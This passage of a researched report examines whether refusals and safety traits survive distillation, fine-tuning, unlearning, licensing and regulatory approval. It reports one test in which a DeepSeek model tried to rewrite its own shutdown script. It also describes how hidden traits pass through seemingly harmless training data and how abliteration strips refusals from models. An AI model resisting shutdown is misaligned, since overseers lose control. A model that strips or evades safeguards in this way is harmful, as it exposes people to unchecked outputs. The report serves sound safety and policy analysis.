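The calculation doesn't show what in the numbers carries the trait, and researchers disagree about it. Schrodi and colleagues point to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Zur and colleagues attribute the effect to token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one word also raises that of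 an unrelated one, such as a number. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by Blank and colleagues, argues that the student learns something close to a single fixed pattern added to its internal activity. These accounts could all be partly right, since a fixed pattern could show up in the text as a few changed tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) is more sceptical and attributes the effect to training with adapters. That is hard to check for the OpenAI models in which the effect is reliable, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

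Later experiments found more kinds of transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used 30 favourite colours, students also became more likely to name colours related to the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a student trained only on its own text can pick up a trait from a judge's scores alone. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

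A liking for owls is harmless, so König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect for weakened refusals in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They suppressed the internal direction behind refusals in two chat models and had those models answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained fresh copies of the original models on those answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

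| Strength of suppression | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The transfer ratio is the rise in the student's compliance with harmful requests divided by the rise in the teacher's. At the highest strength, it was 0.32 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen, though the Llama figure is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's answers were garbled. At moderate strength, Qwen's student became unsafe, but Llama's stayed safe even though its teacher complied with nearly half of the harmful requests.

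This seems to conflict with the finding that the hidden trigger left almost no trace in text. The results probably differ because König and colleagues changed the teacher's internal state on every prompt, which slightly changed its harmless answers too.

### A teacher's attitude to harm

Most of this work used a student and teacher built from the same model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) asked whether a teacher's attitude to harm passes to students from other model families through ordinary schoolwork. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, with endings that accepted harm to people for one version and avoided it for the other. On a test in which a model acting as a manager must choose between its goal and someone's safety, the harm-accepting version avoided harm 24.9% of the time and the harm-avoiding version 56.3%. The two versions had almost the same general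 knowledge and refused harmful requests at almost the same rate.

Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and trained three smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, on each version's answers. Each model avoided harm less often when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers than when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's. For Qwen2.5-7B the rates were 31.0% and 58.7%, a gap nearly as wide as the one between the teachers. The harm-avoiding teacher's students were also less willing to take drastic action when only property was at stake, so they had become more cautious in general as well as less willing to harm people.

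The answers contained no discussion of safety, and the two teachers would have written different tokens at only about 2% of positions. Tang and Yen trained some new students with those positions left out of the loss, and others with the same number of random positions left out. They also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote the text and the teacher only scored it. The table gives the difference in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers, in percentage points.

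| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random positions left out | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Diverging positions left out | 19.6 | 9.5 |
| Teacher's scores only | 7.4 | 9.1 |

The diverging positions contribute far more to the effect than their number would suggest, but they don't account for all of it. The effect also persisted after a third model paraphrased the answers.

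Transfer was weaker from a second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The Granite students barely differed by teacher, and Tang and Yen did not find out why. The choice of teacher also had no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests, but the teachers themselves hardly differed in this respect, so the result leaves open whether a difference in refusals would have passed to the students.

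Later safety training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. This training raised harm avoidance in Qwen2.5-7B from 31.0% to 39.3% when its teacher accepted harm, and from 45.6% to 52.1% when its teacher was the unmodified Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on safe answers alone instead cut harm avoidance to about 3% in both students and raised their compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 60%.

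### How a careful teacher can produce a less safe student

Distilling from a safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took small chat models that already refused harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them. They trained on a public collection of everyday instructions, with a loss that weighted the dataset's answers and the teacher's probabilities equally. Almost none of the prompts gave the teacher a reason to refuse, so the student's refusals were no better protected than in ordinary fine-tuning.

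Distillation did more damage when the training text included the special markers that chat models normally use to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 12.2% of requests on HarmBench before distillation, 29.8% after distillation without the markers, and 39.8% after distillation with them. On another benchmark, Gemma-2-2B's compliance rose from 16.0% to 19.2% without the markers and to 51.4% with them. One plausible reason is that people use the finished model with the markers, so training with them changes its behavior in the same setting where it has to refuse.

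Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's format, but in their results the combination of teacher and student formats seems to matter more. Compliance reached 18.3% when only Gemma's student used the markers and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The large loss appeared only when both used them. However, students without the markers improved less at following instructions.

A student can become less safe even when its training data includes the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of a separate set of test prompts. After training, Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers rose from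 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not statistically significant.

Another model classed about a third of o1-mini's answers as borderline, meaning that they discussed a sensitive subject carefully, for example by giving historical background or steering a dangerous role-play somewhere safe. When Zhang and colleagues removed these answers, the rate of unsafe answers fell below its original level for Llama (5.9%) and Qwen (4.0%), and Gemma's rose only to 12.0%. The students probably learned to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher stopped, since they saw its final answers but not its reasoning. All three students also got worse at school maths, and removing the borderline answers didn't fix that.

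Results for reasoning models are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason, through distillation or otherwise, with instruction-tuned models of the same size. The table gives some of the averages for distilled models.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity under a neutral instruction | 17.7% | 20.3% |
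| Stereotyped answers under a neutral instruction | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Private details leaked under attack | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Questions about events after training refused | 24.5% | 8.2% |

The distilled models protected private data better but stereotyped people more. They also refused harmless questions about ethics and guessed about events they couldn't know about. In a separate comparison using adversarial prompts, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20% to 80%.

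Distillation did not cause all of this difference. One pair compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek started from Qwen's maths model, so the distilled model never had the instruction-tuned model's safety training.

### Passing safety on deliberately

Safety can transfer much better when a developer sets out to transfer it. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM as a teacher. SafeLM is a small model whose developers rewrote its pretraining text for safety. It keeps its refusals well under later fine-tuning but is weak at almost everything else. The student was SmolLM2, a more capable model of the same size with ordinary pretraining.

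The student wrote continuations of prompts from SafeLM's pretraining data, and SafeLM's probabilities corrected them token by token. The full loss was

$$L=0.7\,L_{\text{on}}+0.3\,L_{\text{instr}},$$

where $L_{\text{instr}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on conversations and examples of safe behaviour, which keeps the student useful. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on school maths and measured the attack success rate before and after.

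| Model | Before maths | After maths | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, trained on SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, corrected by an ordinarily trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student, corrected by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Fine-tuning on maths raised the attack success rate by 5.00 percentage points in the student that SafeLM had corrected and by 11.58 in the one with ordinary safety training. The SafeLM-corrected student also kept its general ability instead of inheriting SafeLM's weaknesses. This result required both the right teacher and the right method. All the students looked about equally safe before the maths training, so a test at that point could not have identified the one whose safety would last best.

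Correction probably works better than imitation because the student gets into situations that SafeLM's text never contains. When the student starts to continue a harmful passage, the teacher's probabilities push it away from that continuation. Shang and colleagues checked five harmful words that the original student tended to write. On-policy training reduced their probability nearly to the teacher's level, while training on SafeLM's text reduced it much less.

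The benefit shrinks when the teacher and student come from different model families, partly because their tokenizers split text differently. Shang and colleagues matched stretches of text that covered the same characters before comparing the models' probabilities. After maths training, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 18.7% with ordinary safety training, and 11.9% of the time against Llama-3-8B, compared with 16.7%. When tokens were matched by position instead, the rate for Llama-3.2-3B was 23.6%, worse than with ordinary safety training.

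The SafeLM-corrected student learned to resist accidental drift but did not gain most of its teacher's resistance to deliberate tampering. When 10% of the later fine-tuning examples were harmful, it complied with 51.0% of harmful test questions, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary student. When 20% were harmful, the two students were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM itself complied with 23.2% of the questions.

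Another approach takes fewer resources because it needs no external teacher. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a copy of a chat model refuse everything by adding the model's own refusal direction to its internal activity, then used this copy as the teacher. They applied the on-policy loss to only 50 tokens associated with refusals, so the training did little to shift the probabilities of other tokens. With 100 harmful prompts, the method cut Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.5% without lowering general ability. Llama-3-8B improved only from 3.8% to 3.5%. Both models were tested before any further fine-tuning, so these scores don't measure whether the improvements would survive it.

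### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation loses information, which can help remove dangerous knowledge. After unlearning, a model's weights still hold much of the knowledge that no longer shows in its outputs, but a student with random starting weights learns only from those outputs.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that outputs can be a misleading guide to what a model has retained. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same probabilities, learned Korean about as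 slowly as the English-only model.

The method also worked when the teacher had itself gone through unlearning. Lee and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on Korean and on arithmetic, where they aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Distillation into a randomly initialized student slowed relearning in every case, but how much depended on the teacher's quality. On arithmetic, the teacher produced by the method RMU got 62% of additions and subtractions right and 6.8% of multiplications and divisions, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method's teacher, and the RMU student was correspondingly less robust to relearning. Random starting weights should also make subliminal learning less likely, since the teacher and student no longer start from the same weights.

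The drawback is the cost of training a student from scratch. Lee and colleagues reduce it by damaging the unlearned model partially instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. The student is identical to the unlearned model at $\alpha=0$ and keeps nothing of it at $\alpha=1$. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student on the unlearned model's outputs. More damage makes the student more resistant to relearning but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

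These findings bear on another experiment by Shang and colleagues, who trained Zephyr-7B, which already knew a good deal about biological threats, to imitate one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. After fine-tuning on school maths, its accuracy on biothreat questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while a version treated with RMU went from 28.1% to 36.3%. But Zephyr began the imitation training with its original weights, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model did. Retraining it directly on biothreat text might therefore bring the knowledge back quickly, and fine-tuning on maths would not reveal this.

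### Students that become teachers

Developers can use a distilled model as the teacher for the next one, so small losses might build up. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a theory of this process, borrowed from statistical physics. Let $R$ be the probability that a model answers a harmless request and $S$ the probability that it refuses a harmful one. In their model,

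$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R}+\ln\frac{S}{1-S}=K,$$

where $K$ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. For a fixed $K$, making a model more cautious raises $S$ and lowers $R$. Du and colleagues estimated $K$ at about 3.47 from published data on one model. At that value, a model could score 85% on both measures, or refuse 95% of harmful requests while answering only 63% of harmless ones.

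Each round of distillation reduces $K$ if the next student is smaller, while the teacher's influence pushes it back up. For students with no initial leaning towards answering or refusing, their equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dK}{d\ell}=-aK+4\gamma\tanh\frac{K}{4}.$$

Here $\ell$ counts generations, $a$ is the share of $K$ that a smaller student lacks before distillation, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the teacher's influence. If $\gamma$ is greater than $a$, a positive $K$ settles at a stable positive value. Otherwise it shrinks towards zero, and the models eventually stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If the students start out strongly inclined to answer or to refuse, there is also a range in which $K$ survives only if it was high enough in the first teacher.

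Du and colleagues did no distillation experiments, and a model with only two kinds of request and two kinds of response leaves out a lot. König and colleagues also measured only one round, and they list the effect of repeated rounds as an open question.

### Distillation without permission

Someone who distils a commercial model without its developer's permission often has to work from text alone. For instance, OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues used its answers. The person distilling the model also chooses the prompts, usually to capture a skill such as mathematics or programming, and can discard any refusals.

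Authorised experiments suggest that this will transfer some of the skill but very little of the teacher's conditional behaviour, including its refusals. Broader attitudes might also transfer, as they did to Tang and Yen's students, but transfer varied too much between teachers to be relied on. The methods that passed on safety most reliably require the teacher's probabilities and a developer who wants the student to be safe. The student's refusals will therefore depend mostly on the model it started from and on any safety training its developer adds.

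The original developer may be able to detect the copying if its model's text carries a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern. Tang and Yen cite research in which watermarked text left detectable traces in other models trained on it, although paraphrasing the text first can weaken them. A watermark could help a developer prove where a student's skills came from, but it wouldn't make the student refuse any requests.

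## Written policy: licences, published specifications and legal duties

A developer can also write rules for the people who use a model, which might forbid some uses or require anyone who publishes a derivative to name its parent. These rules aren't part of the weights, so fine-tuning can't weaken them as it weakens refusals. A model that has lost every refusal is still subject to a licence that forbids using it to harass people. But the licence affects only people who know about it and think somebody might enforce it, and each time the model changes hands, the new holder may not know the terms.

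### Terms that travel with the model

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let anyone use, change and share a model, provided they avoid a list of forbidden uses. BigScience (2022), the collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, published a general version called Open RAIL-M. Its list has 13 entries, including impersonating people without their consent and providing medical advice. A ban like the one on medical advice applies however good the model becomes, which is hard to achieve through training. Someone who fine-tuned a model under this licence into an excellent medical assistant would still break the licence by offering it to patients.

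People who pass on the model or a derivative may choose a different licence for it, but the use restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision". They must also supply a copy of the original licence. BigScience's definition of a derivative covers any model trained to perform like the original, including by distillation or on text that the original generated. On paper, the restrictions therefore apply even to a student that shares no weights with its teacher and may have learned none of its refusals.

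Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has similar terms. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must "provide a copy of this Agreement", which incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy. Meta may end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps all these terms.

Meta's terms might require a model distilled from Llama to carry the Llama name but not the use policy. The rule that a derivative's name must begin with "Llama" also covers published models trained on Llama's outputs. But the duty to pass on the agreement covers only Llama itself, derivative works and products that contain them. Meta doesn't define "derivative works", so it's unclear whether a distilled model is one.

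Permissive licences require much less. The MIT licence's grant includes the rights to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute", and its main condition is that copies keep the copyright and licence notice. DeepSeek-R1 has this licence, and ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks licence changes, notes that people may distribute modified versions under different terms. Someone could remove R1's refusals and publish the modified model without breaking the licence.

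A derivative can also be subject to two licences. DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models whose weights they started from, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Most popular models have few restrictions to pass on. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. They did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the licences nor the model cards (documentation pages) mention it. Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face may therefore not know that the policy exists.

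### How often derivatives keep their parents' terms

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the licences of parent and derivative models across 320,065 links on Hugging Face and found that they differed in 14.98% of cases. Over several generations, the chance of at least one change grows. The Granite 3.1 family, for example, spans five generations, with four links from the first model to the last. If each link had an independent 15% chance of a licence change, about 52% of such chains would have the same licence throughout.

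The overall figure probably understates how often restrictions disappear, because it includes parents whose licences were already permissive. Licence changes also tend to be from restrictive to looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, required people to give every recipient of a derivative a copy of the agreement and forbade sexual chatbots. When a derivative of a Gemma model has a new licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those terms.

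However, a new licence label doesn't prove a breach. Open RAIL-M lets people use other terms as long as they include the restrictions, and the label on Hugging Face doesn't show whether they did. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) accordingly describes the conflict as a RAIL parent followed by a non-RAIL derivative that omits the required restrictions. The count may also miss some breaches, because it covers only derivatives whose makers named a parent, and people who ignore a licence are presumably less likely to name one.

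A derivative's model card is also about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. The parents' cards are often not very informative either. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections tend to give general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or the conditions under which safety gets worse.

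Developers also rarely disclose that they trained on another model's outputs, so people who later use or adapt the model can't tell where its way of refusing requests came from. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record a model's ancestors, the source of its alignment training and the results of safety tests. The card would help people work out what a derivative model should have inherited, but it would not help much if the next developer replaced it with an automatically generated one.

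Restrictions are lost even more often when people build models into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into about 136,000 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They judged that 35.5% of the links between a model and a project violated the model's licence. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, such as RAIL or Llama, only 0.4% of projects kept a licence of that kind.

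These figures need care because the projects are programs that run a model, and many of them may contain no modified weights. A program that downloads Llama from Meta when it starts is arguably not distributing Llama. The violation rate also depends heavily on the rules used to judge it. An EU compatibility table designed for ordinary software flagged only 3.2% of the links. Still, the violations look more like carelessness than defiance, since Jewitt and colleagues calculated that the projects could have fixed 86.4% of them by choosing a different licence.

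### Why licence terms are hard to enforce

Chae and colleagues describe several obstacles for a developer who wants to sue over a derivative that breaks its licence terms. The most basic is that a software licence gives permission to use something protected by copyright. Copyright requires a human author, but an optimiser set the weights. No court has settled whether weights are protected. If they are not, people may not need the developer's permission to use them.

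The developer could argue instead that the user agreed to a contract. That is easier if the user had to click a button to accept the terms. Meta's agreement provides for this, but it also treats simply using the model as acceptance. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had notice of them. Someone who downloads a stranger's derivative model, which has a short, automatically generated model card and an MIT licence label, has had hardly any notice of the original developer's policy.

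A use policy can also conflict with the licence it accompanies. Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and lists every requirement for redistributing the work. It doesn't clearly provide for a separate document that forbids some uses, so a court might well let the licence prevail.

Even a clear breach has consequences only if somebody acts on it. BigScience leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion and argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is actively enforcing them. The essay *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that anyone who passes on a model must make the restrictions enforceable but need not enforce them, and that the licence doesn't make clear who could. BigScience also reserves the right to restrict a misused model remotely. That could work for a model on the licensor's own servers, but the licensor has no practical way to disable a copy on someone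 else's computer.

### What Hugging Face takes down

A platform that hosts a model can remove it without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned singing model based on China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff cited the custom licence of a component used to build the model, on the grounds that people were using the model for political purposes. In doing so, Hugging Face applied an upstream licence term to a derivative model. It later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal, so the decision seems to have depended on a complaint.

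Hugging Face has no general rule that derivatives must keep their parents' refusals. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The tags included "uncensored" and "abliterated", the second of which means that someone has cancelled the model's refusal direction. In May, the US radio station WYSU (2026) put the number of abliterated models alone at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Neither figure includes models whose makers didn't advertise the change.

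Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The prohibition depends on a model's purpose, so it doesn't necessarily cover models without refusals. The developer of one popular tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. On 11 November, Stokel-Walker found that the same person still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models that openly advertised offensive uses also remained, and the company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only the one. An uploader can easily evade a rule about purpose by changing the title but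 not the weights. It would be harder to evade a rule about refusals, but the platform would have to test models before and after modification, and ban many that people use for harmless reasons.

### The one-third threshold in EU law

Laws can bind people who never agreed to any licence. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, inform developers who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

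In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

A common estimate of training computation is

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

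$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=6.3\times10^{24}$$

operations, so the threshold is $2.1\times10^{24}$. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens takes $6\times(7\times10^{10})\times10^{7}=4.2\times10^{18}$ operations, which is 500,000 times below the threshold. The developer would have to fine-tune on more than five trillion tokens to cross it. $N$ is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so for this kind of fine-tuning the test amounts to asking whether the new training text is more than a third as long as the old.

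Changes in safety take far less than that. Ten million tokens is roughly 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and Hawkins and colleagues more than doubled a small model's compliance with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmless examples. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of dangerous biology, one six-hundredth of the threshold for models of that kind. Another developer could repeat K2-Horizon's whole final stage of demonstrations without any refusals, using about a seventeenth of the computation needed to count as a provider. Abliteration involves no training, so it could never reach the threshold.

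The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It also doesn't think every fine-tuned version should count as a new model. For the same reason, a developer who crosses the threshold only has to document the changes and the new training data, not the entire model.

This threshold is a sensible way to decide who should document a training run, since a developer who added five trillion tokens has much to document, but it is a poor way to identify models that have become less safe. Lowering it wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit low enough to cover training on 1,000 examples would apply to almost every hobbyist and still miss abliteration. A duty triggered by a change in safety test results would work better, although somebody would have to run the tests to know whether the duty applied.

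The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission also says that each case needs its own assessment. Developers below the threshold may still have duties that depend on how people use the model, such as those for high-risk systems. The rules for those systems have their own tests for when a change requires a new assessment.

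The Act may discourage developers from restricting uses. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from most of the documentation duties, but only if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reads this as ruling out any restrictions on use. On that reading, a company that chose a licence like Open RAIL-M to prevent misuse would have more paperwork than one that chose the MIT licence.

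Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also searched Hugging Face for mentions of the Act. Their November 2026 study covered more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards, collected in September, soon after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Of the 1,012 model cards in that group, 94% contained short statements about compliance or who was responsible for it. These statements seldom explained how anyone had complied, and some owners passed responsibility to the user.

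A model card that declares nothing is weak evidence of a breach. Most of these models are probably small, exempt or well below the one-third threshold, so their owners may have nothing to declare. Other users do very little to enforce the rules, though. Fifteen discussion threads alleged a violation, and one person started ten of them. Other users reported that person for spam in three of those threads.

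### Specifications that outlast a model

A model specification governs the models a developer builds next. If a company trains every new model to behave as its specification describes, the behaviour doesn't have to survive in the weights, because the company reproduces it each time, even in a model trained from scratch.

OpenAI has described its Model Spec as applying up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to change its constitution for Claude in important ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that such documents will influence models for much longer than these plans suggest. One reason is that text from old models ends up in the training data of new ones, but the essay gives more weight to institutional habits. To change a specification, a company has to get its lawyers, engineers, safety researchers and executives to agree again. It has also built its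 training around the existing document and has seen how the resulting behaviour works out over billions of conversations, whereas a new document might cause new problems.

Customers add to the resistance because their software often relies on a model to refuse blatantly harmful requests. If a new version stopped refusing, they would have to add their own filters. Public expectations could have a similar effect. If a company's models are widely known to be impartial about politicians and the company itself, people will notice when one isn't. Forethought supports these claims mainly with reasoning and comparisons to other industries. Its most direct example is OpenAI's difficulty in retiring GPT-4o, whose manner many users had grown attached to.

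OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 is a useful test of the argument. Forethought had given a move by OpenAI from rules towards character as an example of a change that would be difficult. OpenAI made a similar change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. But it kept human oversight of the model and firm boundaries set by the company. The difficulty evidently didn't stop OpenAI from rewriting a lot of the text, though the parts most relevant to safety changed less. We can't tell from one revision whether those parts lasted because of inertia or because OpenAI still agreed with them.

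A written policy can also persist for too long. A Forethought essay warns that rules written for today's models could end up governing far more capable ones. If AI systems began improving their successors within weeks, the people in charge might keep the old specification because they had no time to write a better one. The essay therefore recommends preparing alternatives in advance, including the training data and tests for them. It also recommends particular care when models gain a new ability, because the first default may last. One example is how an AI agent should treat people other than its user.

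A published specification also holds only as long as the company intends to follow it. The company can amend the document at any time, as OpenAI did, and customers who preferred the old version can do little except complain or leave. The specification doesn't bind anyone else, so a person who fine-tunes the company's open-weight model takes on none of the specification's commitments unless the licence repeats them.

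## Outside approval, and when it must be renewed

A company that publishes a specification can stop following it without telling anyone. Some developers therefore ask outsiders to examine their models, and some laws require an assessment before an AI system goes into use. But whoever approves a model has examined only one version of it under particular conditions, and someone may change the model the next day.

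### What an approval attaches to

A sign-off usually begins with a candidate, the exact set of weights the developer means to release. The reviewer gathers evidence about it. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. A reviewer may also test the model, and the results depend on whether it had filters, tools or several attempts at each task. The reviewer then records a conclusion, and someone with the authority to do so approves or blocks the release.

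Evaluating a model is different from approving it. The forum post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". The developer or regulator decides whether to approve a release, and can use METR's findings in making that decision.

Which version the reviewer saw also matters. If a developer keeps training a model after outsiders test a checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training), the released model is strictly speaking a derivative of the one they tested. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside testers both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates, which largely avoids the problem. On its page *Scheming research*, the evaluator Apollo Research likewise specifies that its July 2026 assessment covers GPT-5.6 (Sol).

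Other reviews assess a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific", and METR plans to repeat it periodically. METR examined each participant's most capable internal models at the time and how the company used and monitored AI. Such a conclusion doesn't lapse whenever someone updates a model, but it does little to help a hospital decide whether a particular set of weights is safe to use.

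If the approval records the model file's cryptographic hash, anyone who downloads the model can easily check whether the file has changed. The hash is a short code calculated from the whole file, and altering a single weight changes it. But a mismatch doesn't show what changed. Converting the file to another format changes the hash, and so does removing every refusal. Even if the hash matches, the model may behave differently because of a new system prompt, a search tool or a missing filter, none of which alters the weights.

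Customers of a hosted model cannot inspect its weights, so only the company running it can be sure whether the weights have changed. An approval that customers rely on therefore needs to require the company to tell them when the weights change.

### DeepSeek's separate approvals for the service and the weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on managing systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy requires separate approvals for the hosted service and the downloadable weights, so a model cleared for DeepSeek's website and programming interface doesn't automatically qualify to have its weights published.

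The company's filters stay on its own servers, so a downloaded model runs without them. In a test by Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The lower figure describes the service reasonably well, but it would understate the downloaded model's rate by a factor of more than three.

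DeepSeek will therefore test every model it plans to publish with those filters removed. The tests cover four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight model available and with leading closed models, then assigns it one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
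|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, a possible phased rollout and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

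Each area has its own tiers because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the most dangerous one available for a task such as hacking. DeepSeek doesn't use an overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

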